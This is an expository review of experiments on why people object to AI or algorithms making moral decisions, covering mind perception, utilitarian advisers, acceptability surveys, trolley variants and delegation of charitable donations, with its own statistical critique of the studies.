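Bigman and Gray bootstrapped these figures with 5,000 resamples. The 95% interval was −0.40 to −0.09 for agency and −0.68 to −0.03 for experience, so both effects were distinguishable from zero, though the effect for experience only barely. The interval for the direct effect included zero (−0.18 to 0.49). Taken literally, the model implies that people would not object to a machine they thought could think and feel as well as Dr. Jones.

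The split changes a good deal from one experiment to the next, however.

| Study | Total effect | Through agency | Through experience | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (parole) | −0.80 | −0.39 | −0.09 | −0.32 |
| 3 (surgery, child dies) | −0.45 | −0.23 | −0.37 | 0.16 (n.s.) |
| 4 (failed drone strike) | −0.64 | −0.10 | −0.43 | −0.11 (n.s.) |
| 4, repeated | −0.56 | −0.21 | −0.27 | −0.08 (n.s.) |
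| 5 (drone strike, both outcomes) | −0.81 | −0.25 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| 6 (surgery, child recovers) | −0.36 | −0.33 | −0.18 (n.s.) | 0.15 (n.s.) |

"n.s." means not statistically significant. Agency accounts for about half of the total effect in the parole study and less than a sixth in Study 4. Experience accounts for most of the effect in the two stories that described the human as compassionate and the machine as not, and for much less in the parole study and Study 6, which left those descriptions out. In two of the six analyses, a significant part of the gap remains after accounting for both mediators, so mind perception is at best a partial explanation there.

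### Why mediation doesn't prove the cause

Bigman and Gray randomly assigned people to read about a human or a machine, so the difference in permissibility must come from the decider. But the ratings of the decider's mind were not randomly assigned, and someone who dislikes the idea of a computer ordering an operation may rate it lower on every question that follows. In Study 3, participants answered the permissibility questions before the questions about mind, which makes it easier for their judgments of permissibility to affect their ratings of mind.

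Study 5 contains evidence that judgements of the event affect the mind ratings. Participants credited the deciders with more mind when the strike succeeded (2.89 on average) than when it failed (2.56), although the descriptions of Colonel Jones and CompNet were the same in both versions. Some participants may reasonably have taken success as a sign of good planning. Either way, the ratings reflect more than participants' fixed views of colonels and computers.

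The slope for experience has another weakness. Because the third step holds the decider constant, the slope comes only from differences among people who read about the same decider. Almost everyone gave HealthComp the lowest possible rating for feeling, so roughly four-fifths of the variation in experience ratings in Study 3 came from people who read about Dr. Jones. The analysis mostly shows that people who thought the doctor had more feeling approved more of his decision. It then applies that slope to the difference between a doctor and a machine, even though almost no one in the data saw a machine as having feelings.

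### Giving the decider more or less of a mind

A stronger test varies how much mind the decider seems to have and checks whether permissibility ratings change with it. Bigman and Gray did this with a human in an additional experiment on 485 people, describing Colonel Jones as high or low in agency and high or low in experience. His permissibility rating was 3.27 with high agency and 2.71 with low agency, and 3.24 with high experience and 2.76 with low experience. Both traits therefore influence whom people trust with a moral decision. Even with low agency, the colonel scored well above the 1.90 that CompNet received in Study 5. The samples were different, and people probably still credited him with more of a mind than a computer, but people may also object to machines as such.

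Study 8 tested whether people would find a machine's moral decisions more permissible if it seemed to have emotions. Participants heard a recording of HealthComp, which either spoke in a flat computer voice and said it had no emotions, or spoke expressively and claimed to have them. Permissibility was 2.29 for the flat voice and 2.43 for the expressive one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.321).

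This looks like a failure of the theory, but the test was weak. The expressive voice raised perceived experience only from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5, so most people still didn't believe that HealthComp could feel much. If the slope from Study 3 is right, an increase of that size should raise permissibility by:

0.81 × 0.26 = 0.21

With 240 participants, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 or more, so the observed rise of 0.14 is compatible with both the theory and no effect. Bigman and Gray found signs that the voice had two opposite effects, making HealthComp more acceptable by making it seem to have more of a mind, and less acceptable in some other way. They suggest the second effect came from the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at machines that seem almost human. Participants might also have thought that a computer claiming to have emotions was lying.

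Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, asked people to suppose that an AI had certain abilities instead of trying to persuade them that it did. He surveyed 793 students at the universities of Zurich and Lucerne about an AI that decides, without human intervention, whether to convict someone of an assault that caused minor injuries. The AI was described as either able or unable to empathise with the accused and the victim, and as either always or not always reaching the same verdict on the same facts. Most students rated all four combinations on a five-point scale.

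Empathy raised permissibility by 0.45 points, and consistency raised it by 0.26. Because Schenk manipulated both traits, this is better evidence of cause than the mediation analyses, and it supports the idea that a lack of feeling counts against a machine judge. Empathy's effect was nearly twice as large among students who put a lot of weight on their relations with other people as among those who put little. But the design was mostly within-subjects, so participants could compare versions, which may have exaggerated the effects of both traits. The empathetic AI was also hypothetical, so the experiment can't show that any real system would persuade people that it empathises.

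### Advisers and success rates

Limiting the machine to advice reduced the aversion more than giving it a voice did. In Study 7, 100 people read about Jason's operation and chose who should decide. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr. Jones alone, and 64 chose Dr. Jones after a recommendation from HealthComp. Most people therefore accepted a machine's involvement in a moral decision as long as a doctor made it. This agrees with the Rutgers survey, in which more people would let AI assist with decisions such as hiring and parole than make the final decision. Still, nearly a third did not want the machine even as an adviser that the doctor could ignore.

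Study 9 tested whether people would accept a machine that performed better than a doctor. In one part, 201 people chose between Dr. Jones and HealthComp. When both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate rose to 95% and the doctor's stayed at 75%, 72% chose it. Most people therefore set aside their aversion to the machine for 20 more successes per 100 operations, but 28% still chose the doctor. In the German study, which varied how serious the scenarios were, the algorithm's advantage was only 10 points, and about half of participants chose it in the serious scenarios.

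The advantage nearly disappeared when people saw only one decider. In the other part of Study 9, 482 people read about either Dr. Jones or HealthComp, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%, and gave the usual permissibility ratings. HealthComp averaged 2.49 and Dr. Jones 2.94, and the success rate made no reliable difference. A doctor with an average record scored slightly higher than a machine with a 95% success rate (2.94 against 2.63), but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.067).

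Bigman and Gray attribute this to a known effect in research on choice, in which an advantage carries more weight when people compare two options side by side. A 95% success rate is more impressive next to 75% than on its own. That can't be the whole explanation, because everyone in this part of the study had read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. The two parts also asked different questions. Someone who picks the doctor in a direct choice accepts 20 more failures per 100 patients, whereas someone who rates HealthComp alone can call it impermissible without leaving any patient with a worse decider.

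A better record didn't raise the doctor's rating either. Permissibility ratings seem to measure who has the right to decide more than who decides well, so a machine's better results may have little effect on them. When a hospital announces a new AI system, the public is like the people who see one decider, while a patient choosing between the system and a doctor is like those who see two. The same person could reasonably object to the announcement and later choose the system, which matters for interpreting polls.

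### The missing non-moral comparison

Bigman and Gray acknowledge that they didn't test whether the aversion is specific to moral decisions. To show that morality is the reason for the gap, they would also need to find a smaller gap for a non-moral decision with similar stakes. HealthComp might have scored as badly if it had been choosing between two drugs on purely medical grounds. The students avoided the algorithm when a company's survival was at stake, which shows that people can be wary of machines even where no moral question arises.

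The experiments also used only extreme moral cases. All except parole were about life and death, and none was about an everyday matter such as sharing out a bonus. Participants judged as bystanders, and Bigman and Gray point out that people might feel differently if the patient were their own child. Participants rated only whether a machine may decide, not how much people would blame it afterwards.

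*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* comes closer to isolating what people object to. In its fifth experiment, 302 U.S. residents read about a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour in its supply chain. Half read that the company had already adopted outside rules and needed someone to enforce them. The other half read that it had no rules yet and needed someone to decide which practices were acceptable. Participants then used a slider from 0 (a human called Everett) to 100 (an AI called Evalu8) to rate which would lead to more ethical outcomes.

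The average was 46.89 for enforcing the rules and 34.47 for deciding what they should be (d = 0.34). Both questions were about forced labour, so people mostly withheld discretion. On average, they were close to indifferent about who should enforce the rules, as 46.89 is statistically indistinguishable from the midpoint of 50. But the standard deviations were 38 and 35, so many people put the slider near one end or the other.

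In the paper's other experiments, people even preferred the AI. In one, 259 people rated their intention to buy running shoes at 4.88 out of 7 when an AI checked that the company followed its ethical standards, and at 4.53 when an executive did. In a similar experiment about a bank, participants suspected the AI of fewer ulterior motives than the executive (3.02 against 4.36 out of 7). A machine without wants can't be greedy, so lacking a mind can help it here, although the same lack counts against machines in Bigman and Gray's stories. But participants in these experiments knew that the company paid its executives according to profit, which gave them a good reason to distrust the human.

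### What people prefer across 18 decisions

In *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018) covered a wider range of decisions. They asked people whether humans or computers should decide in 18 scenarios, from sentencing criminals to choosing which advertisements consumers see. People answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely computers" to "definitely humans". Three surveys of about 100 people each, again recruited through Mechanical Turk, produced similar results.

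People tended to prefer computers for decisions such as how closely a vehicle should follow the one ahead. These decisions are less morally charged than a prison sentence, but people had probably also already heard of computers making them. When Kramer and colleagues asked about this directly, people who were more familiar with computers making a particular decision were more willing to let them make it. The link was significant in 16 of the 18 scenarios in one survey but only seven in another. Measures of personality, empathy and political views didn't predict preferences consistently.

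The researchers then tried to change people's minds about computers running kidney exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Participants gave their preferences before and after reading an article about the exchanges. Every version of the article mentioned that a computer could run an exchange. Some versions added that computers already run some exchanges, some that computers are believed to have higher success rates, and some both. Across 177 people in two experiments, preferences moved towards computers by 0.49 points on a five-point scale.

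Oddly, the article with neither addition shifted preferences more than the articles with only one. Kramer and colleagues suspected that people who got one piece of evidence noticed the other was missing. A further experiment with 154 people partly supported this. Those who imagined hearing that computers were already running exchanges moved 0.78 points towards computers. When the text added that there wasn't enough data to say whether computers did better, people moved 0.29 points towards humans. Hearing that others already use a system seems to reassure people only until someone asks whether it works.

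Kramer and colleagues also told some participants that a human could override the computer, which made no significant difference in any of the three surveys. In Study 7, however, most people chose a doctor with a machine as adviser. People may reasonably see these as different arrangements, although the term "human oversight" covers both. A computer that someone can override still makes the decision, and the human may never step in, whereas an adviser leaves the decision with the doctor.

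### Replications in other countries and with newer AI

Bigman and Gray sampled only people in the United States and Canada, and suggested that people in countries where robots are more familiar, such as Japan, might be more accepting. Later experiments in China had mixed results. Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, described crashes in which a human driver or an autonomous driving system had to choose whom to sacrifice. In one experiment (254 people) the choice was between one pedestrian and two, and in the other (269 people) between a pedestrian and the driver. In both, participants preferred to leave the decision to the human.

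In the first of these experiments, 56% of participants said they had experience with fully self-driving vehicles. Such experience evidently doesn't remove the preference for a human driver, at least in a dilemma about whom to kill. Kramer and colleagues, however, measured familiarity with computers making the specific decision being studied.

In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave 195 Chinese undergraduates the trolley dilemma, in which a railway worker or an AI program can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. On a 100-point scale, students judged the AI's behaviour less moral than the worker's (53 against 62) and blamed the AI more (44 against 32), whether or not it diverted the trolley. But they rated the behaviour equally permissible. In a second experiment with 194 students, the only way to save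 the five was to push someone off a footbridge. Students objected to the push itself, and their ratings of morality and permissibility did not depend on whether a human or an AI made the choice.

The wording probably explains part of the conflict. Bigman and Gray asked whether a machine should be allowed to make such decisions, while Zhang and colleagues asked whether the machine's action was permissible. Someone can believe that a machine should never have controlled the trolley and still find its choice acceptable. People's reluctance to let machines decide therefore appears to generalise better than any tendency to condemn what machines do. Earlier trolley experiments cited by Zhang and colleagues are also divided. In some, people found it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four, and in others they judged robots and humans the same way.

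Another difficulty is that Bigman and Gray described their machines as "statistics-based" computer systems, while people who now talk to chatbots may imagine something quite different. The later experiments don't settle this, because their machines, such as Evalu8, are as fictional as HealthComp. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) offers indirect evidence that people credit current AI systems, including ChatGPT, with low to moderate agency and very little experience. If perceived mind is what matters, fluent conversation has so far done little to make machines acceptable as moral decision-makers, and greater acceptance would have to come from perceived agency, which people already grant them to some degree.

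## Other reasons people give for refusing AI

People can object to a machine deciding on parole or surgery without considering whether it has a mind. They may expect it to reason in a way they dislike, believe that nobody will answer for its mistakes, or doubt that it can do the job. Anyone with such an objection would also have rated HealthComp, the hospital computer in Bigman and Gray's stories, below Dr. Jones.

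These reasons lead to different predictions. People who dislike how machines reason should also dislike a human who reasons the same way. People who doubt a machine's ability should become more willing to use it when they learn that it does as well as a person. For people who object that machines can't feel, neither a change in how the machine reasons nor proof of its ability should make much difference.

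### Expecting machines to calculate

Navigation apps find the fastest route and search engines the most relevant page, so people have some reason to think that algorithms make one number as high or as low as possible. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, call this maximisation. They propose that people accept it for choosing a route but object when a decision trades one person's interests against another's. Maximising takes only results into account, so it requires breaking a promise or sacrificing an innocent person whenever that improves the total, but most people think some acts are wrong even when the results are better.

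The researchers first tested whether people expect algorithms, more than human employees, to decide by maximising measurable outcomes. Each of 707 participants considered one of seven decisions that a health insurer makes, such as which customers to send advertisements to or whether to cover a prescribed medicine. They then rated how likely an employee and an algorithm were to decide this way. They rated the algorithm 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, and the gap was about the same for all seven decisions.

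Another 706 people imagined that their own insurer was about to give one of these decisions to an algorithm, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to switch companies. The average was 1.81 for advertisements and 3.38 for prescriptions. Across the seven decisions, people were more likely to say they would switch when the decision was one that people connected more strongly with right and wrong (a correlation of 0.93). The stakes could still explain this, because refusing someone a medicine does more harm than sending them the wrong leaflet.

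Another experiment addressed this problem more directly. About 400 participants considered six decisions that involved choosing between two groups of people, from handing out shop coupons to sending a rescue helicopter in a flood. They rated how far each decision touched their moral convictions and, separately, how important it was. With both ratings in the same model, each extra point of moral conviction moved preferences 0.30 points towards a human decision-maker on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of importance moved them only about 0.09 points, just short of statistical significance.

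This comparison, which the stories about Jason's operation lacked, suggests that moral content matters in addition to the stakes. But the researchers measured moral conviction and did not vary it. Dietvorst and Bartels say they tried to make a decision more or less moral while keeping everything else the same, and that each attempt either failed or changed something else too.

Their last experiment tested the reason for the objection. About 1,500 people read that either a new employee or an algorithm would decide which prescriptions the insurer covers. Half of them also read that the company would train the employee or algorithm to maximise "specific concrete measures of outcomes". The table gives the average intention to switch insurer.

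| Decider | No mention of maximising | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Human employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

The training made people much warier of the employee and only slightly warier of the algorithm, which they presumably expected to maximise anyway. The gap between the two fell from 0.81 to 0.42:

(0.81 − 0.42) / 0.81 = 0.48

So roughly half of the objection to the algorithm disappears when the human decides in the same way. The other half remains, perhaps because people expect even a trained employee to make exceptions. A weakness of the experiment is that the text never said which outcomes the insurer would maximise. Many participants probably thought of profit, so they may have been objecting to a greedy insurer and not to weighing consequences as such.

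### Distrust of utilitarian advisers

Utilitarianism, the best-known moral theory that judges acts by their results, says that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall, with everyone's welfare counting equally. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom to find out how people react when a human or AI adviser reasons this way.

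In the first study, 1,008 people read two dilemmas and gave their own view of each. In one kind of dilemma, someone has to kill a person as the means of saving others, for example by smothering a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find the people hiding in a cellar. In the other kind, the death is a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room with six patients into a room with one soldier. An adviser then either recommended the sacrifice for "the greater good" or rejected it because killing is wrong. Half the participants read that their advisers were human experts and half that they were AI systems, but the advice was the same.

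People trusted the AI advisers less, were less willing to rely on them in future, and would blame someone more for following their advice. They also trusted utilitarian advisers less than others when the death was a means. When the death was a side effect, they trusted utilitarian advisers more, but mainly because 70.3% of participants agreed with them. Among people who agreed with the advice to the same degree, utilitarian advisers were trusted less in both kinds of dilemma.

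The second study (1,030 people) added dilemmas about helping strangers. In one, a woman must choose between a week of building houses for people in need and a week with her lonely mother, who is recovering from an operation. Only 21.9% of participants favoured the utilitarian choice in such cases, and they again had less trust in the adviser who recommended it. Here the distrust came from disagreement with the advice, because it disappeared once the researchers took each participant's own view into account. Participants were also more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice than when a human did.

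In the last study, 377 people read about a man who can stop a bomb from killing his colleagues only by killing one of them. They saw the verdicts of four advisers on three versions of the story. One adviser always recommended the killing and another never did. A third recommended it only when the number of people saved rose from five to 1,000, which is a reasonable ground for changing a verdict. The fourth arbitrarily recommended it only when the man, James, was replaced by a woman, Julie. Participants then guessed which adviser was an AI. Almost half (48.5%) picked the one who always recommended the killing, about twice the 25% expected by chance. The largest share (38.2%) thought the human was the adviser who never recommended it, and participants also trusted this adviser most.

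People expect AI to be utilitarian and they distrust utilitarians, but the data don't quite support this as the reason they distrust AI. The University of Kent's summary of the research, *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, says that people trust AI advisers less than humans "particularly" when the AI gives utilitarian advice, but in the second study's dilemmas about killing, the opposite was true. After the researchers allowed for agreement, utilitarian advice reduced trust in the human adviser more than in the AI, so the gap between them was smaller for utilitarian advice than for other advice. Even when the AI refused to sacrifice anyone, and so was plainly not reasoning like a utilitarian, people trusted it less than a human who said the same thing.

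A weaker form of the explanation may still hold. Participants who agreed with an AI's advice were less confident that they would agree with it next time than participants who agreed with a human's advice. They seem to have treated good advice from an AI as partly luck. If so, only a long record of good advice could change what people expect of an AI.

Utilitarian advice doesn't always count against a machine, either. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency than a warm one when the situation was severe, particularly when the chatbot recommended a utilitarian trade-off. This suggests that people can take a machine that reasons this way seriously when a lot is at stake, though crediting it with moral agency isn't the same as trusting its advice.

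### Five qualities and hiring without human review

Another approach looks at how AI is used rather than how the machine reasons. Eriksson and colleagues predicted the acceptability of 100 uses from the share of people who ticked each of five qualities. The predicted average rating for an organisation's use of AI, such as hiring without human review, starts at 5.92 out of 7, and each quality then moves it by that share multiplied by a coefficient.

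| Quality | Share who ticked it | Coefficient | Effect on rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 64% | −1.64 | −1.05 |
| Creates benefit | 45% | +1.05 | +0.47 |
| Dishonest | 27% | −2.27 | −0.61 |
| Unnatural | 51% | −2.62 | −1.34 |
| Reduces accountability | 68% | −0.99 | −0.67 |

5.92 − 1.05 + 0.47 − 0.61 − 1.34 − 0.67 = 2.72

The actual average was 2.73. Hiring was one of the 40 uses that the researchers fitted the coefficients to, so some agreement is expected. For deciding who is eligible for government benefits, the same calculation gives 4.06, but the actual average was 3.59.

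The most common complaint about AI hiring was that it reduces accountability, but the view that it is unnatural lowers the predicted rating more. If nobody thought the system reduced accountability, the predicted rating would rise to only 3.39, still on the unacceptable side of the midpoint of 4. If nobody thought it unnatural, the rating would be 4.06. These predictions assume that the complaints cause the lower ratings, which the survey can't establish.

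Accountability mattered for organisations' uses of AI but made almost no difference for personal uses (coefficient −0.11). This is probably because someone who uses AI to plan their own meals is responsible for the result, while a job applicant rejected by an organisation's AI needs someone to complain to.

Unnaturalness is harder to interpret. People who call AI hiring unnatural might mean that judging character takes a human, that they have never heard of such a thing, or just that they don't like it. If they just don't like it, calling it unnatural doesn't explain why they reject it. The survey provides some evidence that the ratings reflect more than dislike. People who found a use acceptable and people who found it unacceptable largely agreed on which uses were riskier (a correlation of 0.69), which reduced accountability (0.66) and which were unnatural (0.55), but they barely agreed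 on which were beneficial (0.20). Opponents and supporters of AI hiring may therefore see much the same drawbacks and differ mostly over whether it benefits anyone.

### Reasons in people's own words

Surveys with fixed answers limit people to the options the researchers thought of. For *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) instead asked 197 people to write down why an AI system should or shouldn't be developed and what would change their minds. Of these, 100 judged five AI systems that would do a professional's job and 97 judged five that would help with personal health.

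The health uses differed in their risk level under the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems more strictly the more harm they could do. Acceptance fell by about 5.5 percentage points with each step up the researchers' five-step risk scale. An AI that plans nutritious meals was wanted by 93% of people, compared with 67% for one that gives a medical assessment before a consultation. This fits the idea that people are warier when more is at stake. But each step had only one use, so the uses may also differ in other ways that affect acceptance, and two-thirds of people still wanted the riskiest one.

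The professional uses didn't vary by risk level, and their ranking is a problem for the claim that people accept AI for routine work. About 83% of participants wanted an AI for IT support, 63% an AI telemarketer, 52% an AI lawyer and 38% an AI primary school teacher. Telemarketing is very repetitive and needs no formal education, yet only 46% would use the AI telemarketer themselves. Teaching children to read involves few moral decisions about who is harmed and who benefits, yet the AI teacher was the least acceptable of the ten uses.

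The researchers then used a language model to sort the written reasons, after checking it against 100 answers sorted by hand. Cost-benefit reasons concern results, such as more people getting medical advice. Rule-based reasons are that the act itself is right or wrong, or that a human simply ought to do it. Rule-based reasons appeared in 30% of the answers about the teacher and 22% of those about the lawyer. Cost-benefit reasons appeared in more than 90% of answers about IT support and meal planning. People who gave a rule-based reason were over 20 percentage points less likely to want the system, with other features of the answers held constant.

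This resembles moral repugnance, but most participants were more flexible. Asked what would change their minds, 53.3% mentioned how well the system works, 42.3% its effects on society, such as lost jobs, and 31.8% how people would use it. Hardly anyone wrote that nothing would change their mind. Firm opponents probably look more persuadable than they are, because the question prompted participants to name a condition.

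One participant objected to the AI teacher because "AI would lack empathy", which fits the missing-mind account. Another wrote that humans need human interactions, an objection that would still apply if the machine had feelings. Of the answers about an AI that decides who qualifies for government programmes, 74% appealed to fairness. One participant supported the system because it might be less biased than a person, and another would accept it if it were "only used to read and screen applications but not for making decisions".

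### Capability and personal treatment

In a 2025 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, which pooled the results of many earlier studies, Qin, Lu and colleagues argue that people prefer AI to a human when they believe the AI is more capable and feel that the decision doesn't call for treating someone as an individual. If either condition fails, they prefer the human. On this account, people let AI forecast the weather because it is good at it and the forecast is the same for everyone. They keep it away from matchmaking, where they may doubt its ability and want attention to their own case.

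Castelo and colleagues note that people's low opinion of algorithms at subjective tasks is becoming less accurate. Beliefs about an AI's ability also affect how moral people expect it to be. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, people who read about a highly intelligent AI had higher expectations of its morality than people who read about a less intelligent one, but they still didn't expect it to be more moral than humans.

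Dietvorst and Bartels's experiment with the coupons and the rescue helicopter also tests the two conditions, although they designed it for another purpose. They told participants that the human and the algorithm were equally accurate. The two groups in each decision differed only in size, average age and share of women, so there were no personal circumstances to consider. People still leaned towards the algorithm for one of the trivial decisions and towards the human for the most important one, presumably the flood rescue. Average answers ranged from 4.51 for the first to 3.18 for the second, on a scale where 4 means no preference.

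The remaining reluctance could reflect a moral objection, but it is small, since 3.18 is less than a point below indifference. Some participants may also have doubted that the algorithm was as accurate as a person at choosing whom to rescue, or wondered what accuracy means in such a choice.

### Judging the machine or its programmers

Respondents who condemn a machine in these studies may be thinking of the people behind it. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, tested this by giving 1,002 U.S. adults a variant of the trolley problem. A mine train carrying four miners is about to crash, and the only way to save them is to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. Participants read one of four versions, which differed in whom they had to judge.

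| Whom participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who programme the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the robot's action to be as permissible as the repairman's, which agrees with the Chinese trolley experiment. When the text mentioned that engineers had programmed the robot, the share of participants who found the same action permissible was about nine percentage points lower. Participants therefore don't seem to think of the programmers unless reminded.

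The size of the shift is uncertain because, with about 250 people in each group, the margin of error on the nine-point difference is about eight points. The difference between the repairman and the engineers in whether the train *should* be diverted could also be due to chance (p = 0.058). Chen and Xie's word for the shift in participants' reasoning, "markedly", is too strong for these numbers.

Even so, naming the engineers made the decision less acceptable, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people rejected machine decisions mainly because nobody is accountable for them. Chen and Xie suggest that programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a policy. A repairman who diverts the train makes one terrible choice, but engineers who program a robot to do it have decided in advance to kill the one miner every time. This resembles the worry about maximising, since in both cases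 people dislike a fixed rule that nobody will reconsider when the next case is different.

When participants explained their answers, 12.4% of those who read about the programmed robot said in some form that a robot shouldn't be making such a decision, compared with 7.6% of those who read about the robot alone. Participants' knowledge of AI made no detectable difference to their judgements, so the shift doesn't seem to come from confusion among people new to the technology.

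### Which explanation the evidence favours

The list of 100 uses also includes dangerous technical work, which helps distinguish between the explanations. The uses below come from Eriksson and colleagues, with acceptability rated from 1 to 7.

| Use of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 50% |
| Performing surgery with no doctor present | 1.90 | 96% | 63% |
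| Controlling air traffic without human oversight | 2.20 | 85% | 38% |
| Deciding asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 46% |
| Deciding university admissions | 2.90 | 55% | 48% |
| Triaging patients in an emergency department | 3.75 | 68% | 38% |
| Giving emotional support in a personal crisis | 4.25 | 37% | 58% |

The four moral decisions (sentencing, asylum, admissions and triage) all fall below the midpoint, as the moral claim predicts. But surgery and air traffic control score as low as sentencing, even though whether two aircraft are on a collision course is a technical question. Emotional support, where a lack of feeling should matter most, is the only use in the table that people on average find acceptable. The missing-mind account is about moral decisions, so these results don't refute it, but it can't explain them without also appealing to risk and the absence of a human.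 The wording also makes the ratings harder to interpret, because only the three lowest-rated uses specify that no human is involved.

Of the rival explanations, the expectation that machines calculate has the best experimental support, since half of the gap closed when the insurer's employee calculated too. No comparable experiment supports the explanation based on perceived qualities. Those qualities predict acceptability best, but partly because words like "unnatural" already express some disapproval. Capability also matters, because most people in Bigman and Gray's direct comparison chose HealthComp once it clearly outperformed the doctor.

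The objections that AI calculates and that it lacks a mind may also be less separate than they appear in the experiments, because someone who thinks a machine can't feel pity has good reason to expect it to decide by adding up the numbers. The experiments with AI advisers who refused to sacrifice anyone come closest to separating the two, since the advice followed a moral rule rather than a calculation. People still trusted these advisers less than humans who gave the same advice. Dislike of calculation can explain this only if people thought the AI would go back to calculating the next time.

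## What people do when they face a moral decision themselves

Most participants in the experiments on machine morality judged a decision that someone else would make. They could reject the hospital computer without having to make the choice themselves, because a doctor would decide instead. But someone who faces a moral decision has to make it themselves if they turn the machine down.

Hüholt and Szech had people face a moral decision themselves in two experiments with 5,639 participants in total. The first involved 800 people, mostly students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. The second used larger German and U.S. samples that matched the population by age and gender.

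### Two charities and a delegate

Participants read about two real charities that the evaluator GiveWell ranks among the most effective. If they did nothing, the researchers would give $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough for a mosquito net for one child. If they stepped in, $7 would instead go to Helen Keller International, enough to give seven children vitamin A. Malaria and vitamin A deficiency both kill young children, so either donation could save a life. The choice did not affect participants' pay.

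The researchers modelled this choice on the trolley problem. Both set one beneficiary against several, and in both one outcome happens unless the person acts. Here, though, nobody has to kill anyone, and switching charities only means that one child goes without a net. The choice has no technical answer, and people disagreed about it. Of the students who decided which charity would receive money, 56% picked the seven children. In the larger experiment, 65% of the Americans who made the real choice themselves stayed with the single net.

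Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision. Half could delegate to another participant, whose own choice the researchers would copy, and the other half to an AI they learned nothing about. Delegators would never find out which charity received the money. The researchers carried out the decisions of one participant in ten, except that about half of the larger sample made only hypothetical decisions.

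| Share who delegated | To a person | To an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 6.75% | 17.00% |
| German and U.S. samples, all | 18.32% | 27.80% |
| Same samples, real donation | 15.93% | 29.74% |
| Same samples, hypothetical donation | 20.67% | 25.92% |

In every row of the table, more people delegated to an AI than to another person, and the pattern was similar in Germany and the United States. But at least 70% of people in every group kept the decision for themselves. No participant could choose between the AI and the other person, so the experiments show that people are more likely to delegate when offered an AI than when offered a stranger, not that most people want an AI to decide.

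Reluctance to burden another person doesn't explain why fewer participants delegated to a person than to an AI. Hüholt and Szech tested this with another 592 Americans, telling some that the human delegate had already decided and would have to do nothing more. Of those told this, 11.6% delegated, compared with 11.0% under the original wording and 18.6% when the delegate was an AI.

### The reasons delegators gave

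Among the students who delegated to the AI, 44% wrote that it would make a better decision, and 19% wrote that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, the figures were 4% and 44%. Wanting to hand over responsibility therefore seems to be a much more common reason for delegating to people than to AI.

The counts behind these percentages give a different impression. In one group, 68 of 400 students delegated to the AI, and in the other, 27 of 400 delegated to a person. Nearly equal numbers did so to hand over responsibility, 13 in the AI group and 12 in the other. But 30 students in the AI group delegated because they expected a better decision, compared with one in the other group. So more students delegated to the AI mainly because they thought it would choose well.

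They had little reason to think so. The AI was a neural network that the researchers had trained on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so it imitated people like the human delegates.

People may also not state their real reasons. In the larger experiment, participants picked reasons from a list, and they more often admitted wanting to hand over responsibility when the donation was hypothetical. Hüholt and Szech suggest that this is easier to admit when nothing depends on the decision. People who found the choice hard also delegated more often. In the larger experiment, 41.0% of those who called it very difficult delegated, compared with 16.8% of those who called it very easy. This makes it unlikely that delegators simply didn't care which charity got the money.

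### Real and hypothetical donations

When the donation was real rather than hypothetical, delegation to the AI rose from 25.92% to 29.74%, and delegation to a person fell from 20.67% to 15.93%. Hüholt and Szech summarise this pattern with an odds ratio of 0.60 and write that delegation to AI was 40% less likely in hypothetical decisions than in real ones. This overstates the difference, since 25.92% is only about 13% lower than 29.74%.

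The odds of delegating are the share who delegate divided by the share who don't:

AI, real: 0.2974 / 0.7026 = 0.423

AI, hypothetical: 0.2592 / 0.7408 = 0.350

person, real: 0.1593 / 0.8407 = 0.189

person, hypothetical: 0.2067 / 0.7933 = 0.261

Dividing the hypothetical odds by the real odds gives an odds ratio for each delegate:

AI: 0.350 / 0.423 = 0.83

person: 0.261 / 0.189 = 1.38

The published figure is the ratio of these two odds ratios:

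0.83 / 1.38 = 0.60

The 0.60 figure compares how delegation to the AI and delegation to another person changed when the donation was hypothetical instead of real. The odds of delegating to the AI were only 17% lower in the hypothetical version, and the share of people who did so was 13% lower, or 3.8 percentage points. Most of the difference came from people delegating more to other people when the donation was hypothetical, which the researchers hadn't expected.

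Besides the money, the two versions differed in what happened to participants who didn't delegate. In the real version, they had to choose on a screen with a 20-second countdown. In the hypothetical version, participants only said whether they would delegate, knowing that no choice would follow. Delegating therefore saved effort only when the donation was real. That should have made both delegates more attractive in the real version, so it can't explain why delegation to a person fell.

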